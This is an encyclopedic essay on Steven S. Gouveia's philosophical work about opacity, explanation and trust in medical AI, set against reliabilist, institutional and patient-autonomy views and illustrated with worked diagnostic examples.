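# Steven S. Gouveia on the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine

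## Gouveia's research project and the problem of opaque medical AI

Steven S. Gouveia is a philosopher at the University of Porto, in Portugal, who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine. Medical AI is software, usually trained on large sets of patient data, that helps doctors with diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Much of it is a black box, meaning that a doctor can see the input (such as a scan) and the output (such as a probability of cancer) but not how the software got from one to the other. Gouveia studies how this opacity affects patients' trust in their doctors and doctors' trust in their own decisions. He thinks that AI that produces reasons for its outputs could restore this trust. Some other philosophers hold that a well-tested record of accuracy is enough to justify trust.

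### The Porto project

Gouveia came to medicine from the philosophy of mind. According to his entry in Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese database of academic CVs, he completed a doctorate at the University of Minho in June 2021, with a thesis on how philosophy and neuroscience should study information and qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He then held two short research posts, at a mental-health institute in Canada and at the Catholic University in Braga. In May 2023 he began a project at Porto on rebuilding trust in black-box decision-making, with medicine as its case. The speaker's biography in PhilTech Talks' *Author Meets Critics Session* lists the project's reference as CEECIND.02527.2022 and its length as six years, so it should run until 2029. Since June 2023 he has also been an honorary professor in the medical faculty of Andrés Bello University in Chile.

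The project's most regular output is an online seminar series, Rebuilding Trust in AI Medicine, or rTAIM. Gouveia presented the project there on 17 May 2023. The seminars are billed as monthly but held slightly less often. PhilEvents' *The Role of AI in Medicine* (2026) announced the 25th for 25 February 2026, with Ricardo Ramírez-Barrantes of Andrés Bello speaking on computer vision in cancer diagnosis. Not all the speakers are philosophers. In July 2024, according to PhilEvents' *12th rTAIM Monthly Seminar* (2024), Francesco Prinzi of the University of Palermo, who builds diagnostic models, spoke about why so few such models reach clinics. In *17th RTAIM Seminar + 4th Inter. Conf. Ethics of AI*, Gouveia (2025) advertised an April 2025 seminar on pain-management apps and who benefits from them.

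Gouveia also runs a series of conferences on the ethics of AI, which range well beyond medicine. He organised the second in Porto in November 2023, with keynote speakers from Ghent, Macerata and Porto. The call for papers, 3ICEAI's *3rd International Conference on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), scheduled the third for the Azores in September 2024. The fourth returned to Porto in July 2025, and its book of abstracts, 4ICEAI's *4th International Conference on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Gouveia as chair. There are also smaller meetings. At a workshop in June 2025, advertised in the Instituto de Filosofia's *Workshop AI ETHICS EXPLORED* (2025), Elena Popa of the University of Seville spoke on trust in AI as trust in institutions, and Gouveia gave a commentary. Gouveia's *Call for Abstracts* (2026) invited papers for another Porto workshop, on the ethics and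 politics of AI, on 2 July 2026.

For a general audience, Gouveia wrote the magazine essay "Medicine Unleashed: The AI Odyssey", published in *SHARE Magazine* in 2023, and gave a TEDx talk in Lisbon in September 2023. His CV lists the talk as "Steering AI's Ship". In *TEDx Talk on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he later announced a video titled "Art, sex, and medicine: 3 ethical dilemmas for AI", which appears to be the same talk.

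The core scholarly work is much smaller than this list of events might suggest. The argument about trust appears mainly in "Crossing the Trust Gap in Medical AI", a 25-page paper that Gouveia wrote with Jaroslav Malík. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists it as published in *Philosophy and Technology* in 2024. His other journal papers from that year are about phenomenology and whether AI has any form of subjectivity. Two papers from 2019, before the project began, are about responsibility for harm that AI causes.

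The rest is mostly editing. *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection Gouveia edited, covers subjects from social robots to literary translation. The *Palgrave Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 985 pages, with sections on explainability and on responsibility. Gouveia co-wrote one chapter, on an Aristotelian account of responsibility. The opening chapter, Mehmet Unver's *Re-Aligning Value Alignment* (2026), went online on 1 May 2026. Bloomsbury scheduled a third collection, *AI Ethics Explored* (2026), for September 2026. Four of its sixteen chapters deal with healthcare. In one of them, Gouveia argues for putting medical AI ahead of other uses of the technology, an argument he had presented to critics in September 2025.

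### How a classifier learns, and why its reasons are hard to recover

On 21 November 2023 Gouveia gave a talk in Lisbon titled "Is there a Black-Box Issue in AI Medicine?" The abstract, on the website of CFCUL, the University of Lisbon's centre for the philosophy of science, illustrates the problem with an AI model that identifies malignant cells in medical images.

To build such a model, pathologists first label each image in a large collection as malignant or normal. The computer represents an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and feeds the output into another layer, which repeats the process. After many layers, the network produces a single number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the cells are malignant.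 This estimate is useless at first because the weights start out random.

Training corrects the weights. For each image, the program compares the estimate with the pathologist's label and calculates a penalty, commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the cells are malignant and the network gave that a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.20; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The program uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the penalty, then moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers then test the network on images it has never processed and report the share it gets right as its accuracy.

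The pathologists supplied only verdicts, not descriptions of enlarged nuclei or ragged cell borders. The network developed its own features, whatever they are, because they reduced the penalty. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, call this automatic feature extraction, and it is a large part of why deep learning (using networks with many layers) does so well on medical images. It also makes the network's verdicts hard to explain. Anyone with the file can print out every weight, but there may be millions of them, and a feature that a pathologist would recognise is usually spread across a great many.

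Training also does not favour features that a pathologist would accept. Suppose most of the malignant images came from one hospital, whose microscope gives a slightly darker tint. Relying on the tint would then reduce the penalty just as relying on a misshapen nucleus would, and test images from the same hospital would not expose the mistake. Gouveia makes the general point that it may not be evident which traits the model uses to tell malignant cells from normal ones.

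### Kinds of opacity, and explainable AI

Zhang and Zhang give two reasons besides complexity why a system may be opaque: a company may keep its algorithm as a trade secret, and people without training in programming may be unable to understand an algorithm that a specialist could read. Regulation can reduce the secrecy, and education can help people understand the algorithms. But Zhang and Zhang argue that complexity is inherent in machine learning, and they use the term "black box" only for systems that are opaque because they are complex.

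Gouveia's own usage is looser. In the Lisbon abstract, he attributes opacity to the structure of AI models, and so to their complexity. But his abstract for a Budapest lecture, printed in the HUN-REN Institute of Philosophy's *Talk by Steven Gouveia* (2025), calls a system a black box when the practitioner knows its inputs and outputs but has no access to what happens inside and cannot offer an explanation. A simple scoring formula that its maker refuses to publish would meet that definition. Publishing the formula would solve the problem without any new method of explanation, so Gouveia's proposals matter chiefly for systems that remain opaque even when everything about them is public.

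He also writes in the Budapest abstract that "most" AI systems in medicine are pure black boxes, a strong claim for which he gives no count. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, say "many", with deep learning as their example, and Zhang and Zhang point out that not all algorithms are black boxes. Early medical AI followed rules written by people, which a doctor could in principle read.

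Explainable AI, or xAI, covers methods meant to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly. Others keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. For the malignant-cell model, this might be a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the score. The overlay shows a pathologist where to look but not which features of that region mattered, and it may not match how the network reached its result.

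Zhang and Zhang report a consensus among computer scientists that the most accurate algorithms tend to be the least transparent. If that is true, a hospital that insists on a transparent model may miss more diagnoses. The trade-off is not settled, though, and Prinzi's seminar included a proposal for avoiding it.

Prinzi distinguished three audiences for explanations: developers, who need them to check their results; clinicians, who want to compare the model with the medical literature; and patients, who want to understand a decision about themselves. The paper *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, which draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, similarly argues that an explanation's success depends on its audience and purpose, so revealing information about a model is not enough by itself.

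### Four harms

Gouveia names four harms of opacity in the Lisbon abstract. The most immediate is doubt about whether a model is valid and safe. Nobody can predict when the malignant-cell model will fail without knowing what it responds to. Zhang and Zhang note that developers train most medical AI on past records, and that performance may drop when new patients differ from the old ones. A software flaw can also spread further than one doctor's error, because the software repeats it wherever it is used. The best-known case they cite is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which reportedly often recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments after training on hypothetical patients. They blame the data for that failure, however. Opacity makes such faults harder to foresee but not impossible to detect. A doctor could have noticed this one by comparing Watson's recommendations with clinical guidelines.

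Gouveia holds that professionals and patients must understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis or a course of treatment, and a bare probability does not provide that reasoning. Zhang and Zhang ask how a doctor who does not know why the algorithm reached a diagnosis could persuade a patient to accept the treatment. In the research they summarise, patients generally rejected unexplained AI in diagnosis and treatment but accepted it for tasks such as registration and billing, while doctors seemed even more averse. That research predates the wide use of chatbots, and attitudes may well have changed since.

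Bias is the harm with the most concrete evidence, but Gouveia overstates his case here. He writes that opacity makes bias hard to identify and stop, "making its correction impossible". Zhang and Zhang describe an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Because less money went on the care of Black patients, the algorithm rated them healthier than they were. Comparing the scores with patients' records showed that these patients were much sicker than their scores implied, and that comparison didn't require seeing inside the model. Zhang and Zhang also describe a melanoma detector that is hard to use on darker skin because its image collection contained so little of it, and they suggest more varied data as a remedy. So people can find and correct some biases in a system they cannot explain. Opacity does prevent them from searching for bias by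 reading the model's reasons, which matters most for groups that nobody has thought to compare.

Gouveia's remaining worry is that opaque models delay medical discovery. New treatments and diagnoses often start from a mechanism, an account of how a disease produces its effects, and he argues that opaque models give no access to one. The malignant-cell model might respond to a feature of tumour cells that no pathologist has described, and researchers would miss this valuable clue. But making the model transparent would not reveal the mechanism either. Zhang and Zhang stress that AI analyses statistical correlation, not medical causality, so researchers who recovered the feature would have only a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

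### Trust and reliance

People rely on thermometers and lifts when they act on the expectation that these will work. Trust in a person involves more, which is why a patient may feel betrayed by a careless doctor but only inconvenienced by a broken thermometer. Zhang and Zhang adopt the philosopher Simpson's idea that trust arises from our dependence on other people's cooperation. Things cannot cooperate, but we can still be unsure whether they will prove reliable, and Zhang and Zhang call the attitude involved in such cases "predictive trust".

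Whether anyone can properly trust an AI system is therefore disputed, and Starke and Ienca describe the debate as fierce. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) uses Stephen Holland and David Stocks's framework, which distinguishes reliance from specific trust and general trust, and argues that clinical use of AI needs trust at three levels. Patients must trust physicians to interpret the outputs responsibly, physicians must trust the tools to provide reliable and transparent reasoning, and institutions must trust that the systems will not compromise professional standards. On this account, patients must judge the physician's reliance on the software but need not have any attitude to the software itself.

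Gouveia's vocabulary fits this only in part. In the Budapest abstract, the practitioner *relies* on the AI system, while trust breaks down between patient and doctor and between the doctor and "the medical process itself". A patient can trust a doctor, but a process is not a person, so the doctor's loss of trust in it might be only doubt about its reliability, which better testing could resolve.

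### From an "epistemic gap" to a proposed solution

Gouveia's talks on medical AI dealt with knowledge before they turned to trust. In the autumn and winter of 2022, he spoke in Porto, Rio de Janeiro and Santiago de Compostela on an "epistemic gap" in algorithmic medicine. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, so the gap was presumably between what an algorithm delivers and what a doctor can claim to know. In 2023, his titles moved from an ethical analysis of "black-box medicine" in Salamanca in April to the search for explanation in Lisbon in July and "Bridging the Trust Gap" in Vienna in August.

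The stated aim of Gouveia's Lisbon talk that November was to determine whether there is a black-box issue at all. He was probably testing his premise more than doubting it, since he had been speaking of a trust gap for months and the abstract sets out the harms before it raises the question. By his Budapest lecture of 11 February 2025, he had dropped the question. He took the gap as given and proposed to remedy it with a form of explainable AI modelled on how doctors reason their way to a diagnosis and explain it to others.

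## Gouveia's argument that medical AI should explain itself as doctors do

Gouveia calls the loss of trust that opaque AI causes the "Trust Gap". He and Jaroslav Malík proposed a way to close it in *Crossing the Trust Gap in Medical AI*. The abstract of that paper concentrates on the remedy. Gouveia (2025), in *Anyway, he looks like a [AI] Doc, doesn't he?*, the abstract of his Budapest lecture, describes how the gap arises. Together the two abstracts support an argument with six premises:

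1. Medical AI can be more accurate, reliable and efficient than doctors working without it.
2. Where it is, doctors ought to rely on it when they decide what is wrong with a patient.
3. Most of these systems are opaque, so doctors cannot explain how they arrive at their outputs.
4. When doctors rely on something they cannot explain, patients lose trust in them, and they lose trust in the medical process themselves.
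5. In medicine practised by humans alone, explanations that are abductive and social help to repair such losses of trust.
6. AI can potentially give explanations of this kind.

The conclusion is that such explanations could restore trust at both levels.

The argument depends on AI outperforming doctors. If the software were no better than the doctor, she could ignore it whenever its output puzzled her. Because it is better, ignoring it may deprive the patient of a correct diagnosis, and each gain in accuracy strengthens her reason to rely on something she cannot explain. So if Gouveia is right, engineers cannot solve this problem by improving accuracy alone. The second premise needs qualifying, since a system that does better than doctors on average may still do worse on some kinds of patient.

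The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as normal, the software rates it as probably cancer, and she orders a biopsy. She cannot tell the patient what the software found or work out why her own reading was wrong. Onder, Rudra and colleagues note in *Trust Over Time* that trust in medicine has traditionally grown through repeated contact and professional judgement, and here the radiologist has set her judgement aside. Gouveia's opponents disagree with him mainly about whether a good record of accuracy could make up for that.

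### What makes an explanation abductive and social

Peirce used "abduction" for inference from an effect to a hypothesis about its cause. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the example of coming home to a wet lawn and inferring that it rained. The inference has the form "if A, then B; B; so perhaps A". As a deduction this would be a fallacy, because a sprinkler could also have wet the lawn. Floridi and colleagues distinguish weak abduction, which only produces a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, which picks the best of several and is close to inference to the best explanation. The criteria for "best" include simplicity, fit with background knowledge and how much of the evidence the hypothesis explains.

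Gouveia and Malík hold that abduction is crucial to medical reasoning, and diagnosis fits the description of abduction well. *The logic of medical reasoning* (2025), a qualitative study, also gives abduction a pivotal role, especially in complex cases that standard protocols do not cover. Deduction and induction matter too, because a doctor deduces what effects a disease would have and learns by induction from past patients how often those effects occur.

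Gouveia and Malík call explanation "social" in the sense that one person gives it to another, who wants to know something in particular. Following a 2019 paper by Miller, they think an explanation should answer a contrastive question: "Why had P happened instead of Q?" Q depends on who is asking. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, doctors need causal detail that justifies a treatment, while patients need an account in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes they can understand. Ploug and Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

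Gouveia and Malík call their approach a "pragmatist turn". They begin with how people explain things to each other in medicine and then ask which AI technologies could explain things the same way. In their view, the current approach to explainable AI offers no real solution.

### A patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray

Suppose a man comes to hospital with a fever and a cough, and an X-ray shows a shadow in the upper part of one lung. Ordinary bacterial pneumonia would explain these findings, but so would tuberculosis or a tumour that has blocked an airway and led to an infection behind it. Pneumonia is the most common of the three in most places, so the doctor starts with that hypothesis. But the man has been coughing for six weeks, and a course of antibiotics has not helped. Ordinary pneumonia doesn't explain these facts well, so the other two hypotheses become more likely.

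A version of Bayes' theorem that Floridi and colleagues give describes this kind of adjustment:

P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The probability of a hypothesis *h* after some evidence *e* is proportional to the prior probability of *h* multiplied by the probability of *e* if *h* is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that the doctor now puts tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and a tumour at 30% each. She sends a sample of sputum (coughed-up mucus) for a test that is positive in 85% of patients with tuberculosis and 2% of patients without it. A positive result would raise tuberculosis to about 97%. A negative result would lower it to about 9% and raise the other two to about 45% each, and she would then order a CT scan to distinguish between them. Philosophers disagree about whether inference to the best explanation is an informal version of this calculation, but either way the doctor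 is comparing rival causes and looking for evidence that favours one of them.

If the test is positive, a colleague might ask why the doctor diagnosed tuberculosis instead of pneumonia. She would mention the long cough, the failed antibiotics and the test. The patient might ask why he has to stay away from his family instead of just taking tablets, and she would tell him how the disease spreads. Both answers rest on the same diagnosis, but neither would answer the other person's question.

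Now suppose an AI system labels the X-ray "tuberculosis" and supplies a heat map with the shadow coloured red. All three hypotheses predict a shadow, so the map gives no reason to prefer tuberculosis. It leaves out the cough and the antibiotics, which the X-ray cannot show, as well as the rival diagnoses and the test that would distinguish between them.

Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, find the same shortcoming in explainable AI generally. Current methods list what influenced an output, and the user has to turn the list into an answer to "why". They also criticise counterfactual examples, which show how a small change to the input would have changed the output. A bank's system might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher degree. This may be true of the model, but she cannot act on it without years at university.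 Medianovskyi and Pietarinen conclude that explainable AI needs genuine abduction, which they think machine learning lacks because it works by induction, generalising from many examples.

### Sonna and Grastien's abductive explanations

In computer science, "abductive explanation" also has a formal meaning. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, define it as a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's decision. Any patient with those features would get the same decision, whatever their other features, and removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee.

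A model might report tuberculosis whenever a patient has a shadow on the lung together with either a fever or a long cough. For a patient with all three, the output has two abductive explanations: shadow and fever, or shadow and long cough. A program can find one by starting with the patient's full list of features and removing them one by one, putting back any feature whose removal would allow the output to change.

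Sonna and Grastien used this method to check whether models rely on the same evidence as doctors. They looked for a "critical property", a combination of features that is enough by itself for a positive diagnosis. By their strict standard, a model is aligned with clinical reasoning for a given patient only if it gives the positive diagnosis and every abductive explanation of that diagnosis contains the critical property. They trained three simple classifiers: a single-layer neural network, a logistic regression and a model fitted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

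| Dataset | Size | Cases with the critical property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 569 tumours, 30 measurements each | 180 | The best model was aligned in about 14% of these cases |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 patients, 13 features each | 37 | Misalignment ranged from under 6% to about 14% |
| Mental health in the technology industry | 1,242 survey responses, 10 features each | 16 | Too few cases to test |

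All the models Sonna and Grastien tested gave the expected diagnosis in every critical case, so the poor result on the breast data concerns only the models' reasons. They suspect that data preparation made the difference, because they had divided the heart measurements into high and low at clinically meaningful thresholds but split the breast measurements at the median. They did not test this explanation thoroughly.

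On the mental-health data, the models had to predict whether someone had sought treatment. The most influential feature for the logistic regression was being a US citizen, which mattered in 158 of 553 positive cases. Doctors would not consider citizenship a symptom, and an accuracy score would not have revealed the model's reliance on it, so the method can help people audit a model.

The alignment figures are much weaker evidence about clinical reasoning. Sonna and Grastien extracted the critical properties from the training data, not from doctors, so the 14% measures agreement with a pattern in a dataset. There also seems to be a mistake in the breast data, since they treat 357 cases as positive, which is the number of benign tumours in the dataset. The rules they report should not be read as medical facts.

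Even with perfect data, these explanations would not do what Gouveia and Malík want. In the imaginary model, a shadow and a long cough explain the output "tuberculosis", whereas in a diagnosis tuberculosis explains the shadow and the cough. A minimal set of features contains no cause of the illness and no comparison with a tumour or pneumonia. It is also just as rigorous when the model's rule is bad, as with citizenship. It does guarantee that the features were sufficient for the output, a guarantee that explanations that sound more like a doctor's often lack.

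### Whether language models perform abduction

After comparing several AI technologies, Gouveia and Malík place their hopes in large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and in transformers, the type of neural network behind them. They see in both a "noteworthy potential" for abductive reasoning and expect a "paradigm shift" in how AI systems explain things. An LLM can produce an answer in the right form. Given the man's history, it could list the three diagnoses, argue for one and recommend a sputum test.

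Floridi and colleagues think this form is misleading. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, an LLM may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then pick the battery as the more likely cause, much as a mechanic would. In their view, the model has reproduced a pattern from explanations people have written, including the habit of ending with the most likely cause, without making any inference about cars. They say LLMs have a stochastic core, meaning that they work by probabilities over words, and only appear to reason abductively.

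They expect this to cause trouble with unusual patients. A model may give a diagnosis that its training text strongly associates with the symptoms and miss a rarer one, or it may invent a syndrome with a plausible name. They also worry about "over-abduction", where a model offers an explanation although the evidence does not justify one. In the X-ray case, that would mean diagnosing tuberculosis before anyone had tested the sputum.

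How often this happens has to be measured, and the answer changes quickly. Floridi and colleagues discuss text-only models up to GPT-5.1, but some of the failures they cite involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and models have improved a great deal since then. A hospital could test a current model by adding a negative sputum result to the record and checking whether tuberculosis moves down the list and a tumour moves up.

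But Floridi and colleagues also make a philosophical claim that no test score would refute. They hold that an LLM does not understand what it writes and cannot check a hypothesis against the world. They take the use of external tools for this checking as confirmation that the LLM alone was not reasoning. I find this inference unconvincing in medicine, where doctors also depend on laboratories to check their hypotheses.

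That step matters less for Gouveia's purposes, because Floridi and colleagues concede that an LLM can usefully suggest hypotheses for a person to evaluate.

Neither of Gouveia's abstracts directly addresses the objection, though both mention only AI's potential. The abstract of another of his papers, listed on PhilPeople, suggests how he might reply. He credits LLMs with "striking competence" in processing information and solving problems, but considers it a stronger claim that they are "cognitive subjects", able to produce and endorse knowledge claims. On that view, an LLM could supply a good abductive explanation without believing it, and the doctor would decide whether to endorse it.

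### Whether a doctor and a machine can hold an explanatory dialogue

If explanations are social, the doctor must be able to ask further questions. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, imagine such an exchange about a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The AI system attributes her symptoms to autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, together with a respiratory infection. The doctor asks why it could not be acute leukaemia, which would also explain them. The system answers that leukaemia would not explain why laboratory tests found panagglutinin, an antibody that clumps red cells from almost any donor, but no blasts (immature blood cells).

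This is very close to what Gouveia and Malík ask for. The doctor asks a contrastive question, and the system replies by comparing how well two diseases explain the evidence. Yet Bodlović and colleagues argue that once the doctor brings up leukaemia, she wants a justification for accepting the diagnosis. They therefore don't see the exchange as primarily an explanatory dialogue, whose purpose is to transfer understanding between the parties.

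Bodlović and colleagues argue that someone who understands why a diagnosis is correct can also reason about similar cases, such as whether the diagnosis would change if the woman had once been addicted to drugs. She was not, so the doctor does not need that answer to treat her. Some hypothetical questions are useful, such as what symptoms leukaemia would have produced, but only because they help the doctor choose the right diagnosis. Bodlović and colleagues add that understanding can be too easy to achieve, since a system might ignore a relevant symptom, arrive at the correct diagnosis by luck and still convey why that diagnosis is correct.

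Gouveia and Malík, by contrast, write that explanations should provide understanding. The disagreement may partly reflect the two levels of the trust gap. Bodlović and colleagues consider only the doctor's exchange with the machine, and a doctor deciding whether to act needs justification. A patient asking her doctor why she is ill may well want understanding. An explanation that helps at one level could therefore fail at the other, and it is unclear from the abstracts how Gouveia would handle such a case.

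### Persuasive explanations that misreport the system

The answer about anaemia explains the patient's symptoms but not how the system reached its diagnosis, which it may have done on quite different grounds. Suppose a classifier labels the man's X-ray "tuberculosis" because the image bears the mark of a portable scanner used on a tuberculosis ward. An LLM receives this label with his medical record and writes that the long cough and the failed antibiotics point to tuberculosis. Both facts are true and relevant, but neither influenced the classifier. If the label had been "tumour", the LLM could have used the same facts to argue for a tumour.

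Such an explanation is unfaithful, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence. Heat maps can mislead in the same way. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a report on a 2026 paper by Savage and colleagues, warns against explanations that look persuasive but fail sanity checks. One such check scrambles the model's weights to see whether the heat map changes. If it barely changes, the map was not showing what the model had learned.

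This is a serious problem for Gouveia because he aims to restore trust, and an unfaithful explanation might do that very effectively. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* distinguishes users' trust in a system from its actual trustworthiness, and reports that only about 5% of explainability studies include any human-centred evaluation. A survey showing that doctors trusted an AI system more after reading its explanations would not show that their increased trust was justified.

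*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* examined whether doctors trust a system more when it reasons as they do. Researchers compared the features that clinicians gave as reasons for a diagnosis with those that an AI system gave. They measured the overlap as twice the number of shared features divided by the total number on both lists. If a clinician named three features and the system two, with one in common, the overlap would be 2/5, or 0.4. Across 871 images on which the clinician and the system agreed about the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, which is statistically significant but very weak. Explanations may still increase trust, as the study's title indicates, but a close match with the doctor's own reasons seems to contribute little.

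Gouveia's abstracts do not address unfaithful explanations. He could reply that doctors are not fully transparent either. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards, and her colleagues judge those reasons by checking them against the patient. They could check an AI system's reasons the same way. In the X-ray case, a sputum test would show whether the man had tuberculosis, however the classifier arrived at its label.

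The reply works where doctors can check the reasons themselves. But the argument's premise is that AI can be more accurate than doctors, and some of that advantage may come from patterns that doctors do not recognise. If a classifier detects early cancer from a texture that no radiologist has described, an explanation in familiar medical terms will either leave out the texture or cite something else. A faithful explanation would have to mention the texture, but the radiologist could not judge from her own training whether it was a good reason.

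## Whether an accurate medical AI also needs to explain itself

A radiologist who cannot judge an AI system's reasons can still ask how often the system is right. Some philosophers think she is entitled to rely on the system if it is right often enough. Others think that patients need more than a track record when they decide about their own treatment, or that doctors should give the record little weight until they know who produced it and how.

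### Reliabilism and the lithium argument

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how the retina works. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma apply this idea to medical AI. Ganapini (2021) summarises their position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* as the view that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if its algorithm is correct most of the time.

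A single accuracy score cannot establish that a medical AI is reliable. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) also calls for tests on new data, comparison with rival and earlier systems, and advice from experts at every stage of design. Ganapini objects that the signs of reliability are still unclear.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that post-hoc explanations solve the problem of opacity. A doctor who doubts an algorithm must also trust a second one that explains it. This is a good argument against explanations produced by a black box, but it does not apply to models simple enough to read directly.

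Ganapini distinguishes believing an output from treating it as sufficient reason to act. On Durán and Jongsma's reliabilist view, reliability can justify the belief but rarely the action, because the doctor must still interpret the output in light of the patient's situation. They want humans to stay in the loop. This works well when the doctor knows something the software wasn't given, such as that an old operation left a scar on the lung. If she has the same information as the software and disagrees with it, she can tell from its record that it is usually right, but not whether it is wrong this time.

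The philosopher Alex John London argues from the history of medicine that what matters for patients is careful testing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Wrong explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote him calling it "simply a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models as a blanket rule without proof of compensating benefits.

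However, the comparison with lithium sets a high standard for AI. Doctors accept lithium because trials showed that patients who took it did better. An accuracy score measures only how often a model's outputs match the labels on test cases. London's argument therefore best supports AI systems that researchers have tested like drugs, by measuring what happens to patients.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the argument defeats the case for a total ban on black boxes, but point out that it leaves open whether a system that doctors can interpret would be better still. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

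### Trust in the people behind a system

Theunissen and Browning think that accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations both leave out the people who build and run the system. Their example is Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease. The developers trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs, and it was about 90% accurate. In clinics, many photographs were blurred or off centre, so the software often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses.

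Theunissen and Browning therefore call for an "institutional explanation", in which the developers and the hospital tell doctors what the system is for, which patients supplied the training data, how clinicians took part in the design, where the system is less reliable and when its next audit is due. They compare this with surgery, where a consent form reassures patients because they already trust surgeons' training, certification and peer oversight. An accuracy score likewise reassures doctors only if they have grounds to trust the institution that supplies it.

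Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to a well-known neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a doctor who took it to mean that these patients needed less care would have endangered them. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post-hoc explanation would only have named asthma as the main factor, leaving the doctors as puzzled as before. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed each patient would receive the care such patients usually got.

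That seems too dismissive of the post-hoc explanation. Seeing asthma listed as a factor that *lowers* the risk would have prompted someone to ask why, and an institution can warn doctors only about problems it has noticed. Theunissen and Browning themselves accept that such explanations help engineers find errors.

They are more persuasive about how the case for using an algorithm changes over time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning consider this defensible at first, when doctors had little else to go on. They think that eight months later, when the virus and the patients had changed, using it without independent tests was no longer acceptable. Because a track record can go out of date, reliabilists need institutions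 that keep checking it.

On this view, the distrust of "the medical process" that Gouveia describes can also be understood more specifically as distrust of the people who select, test and monitor the software. If doctors distrust those people, better explanations of individual outputs may not help.

### What a patient needs to know before consenting

Gouveia demands reasoning that patients, too, can understand. Bjerring and Busch give a fuller argument from patient autonomy in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. Like Gouveia, they hold that doctors should normally follow an AI system that outperforms them. They argue that this duty conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together.

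Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A highly accurate network uses hundreds of variables to estimate her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only cite the network's accuracy. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy or hormonal treatment. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option, but Mary strongly prefers one of the low-ranked treatments and cannot find out why it ranks so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she cannot make an informed decision. They admit that the case is extreme and that many medical AI systems will be less opaque.

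A reliabilist could answer that the number is informative. If the network is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 women who receive this score will develop the disease, and Mary can plan her life around that risk without knowing which variables produced the score. London's examples support this answer, since patients consent to lithium without learning how it works.

Bjerring and Busch reply that the doctor still knows a lot about such a drug, including who took part in the trials and how well it worked for them. A network, by contrast, might combine education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy into a pattern that no one can make sense of. But developers can also report whom they tested a network on and how often it was wrong, so the difference from lithium is smaller than Bjerring and Busch suggest. Mary still can't tell from error rates why the network ranks surgery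 first *for her*. It might have responded to something about her tumour, or its developers might have designed it to maximise survival regardless of her quality of life. She could reasonably reject the ranking in the second case.

Theunissen and Browning report a real case, which one of them heard from a friend. After gruelling chemotherapy had removed her cancer, her doctors told her that an AI system predicted a much lower chance of recurrence if she had another round. They pressed her to accept. They could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. Only the question about factors requires explainable AI. Good documentation would have answered the other three. Whatever she learned about the software, she would still have had to decide for herself whether the benefit was worth more chemotherapy.

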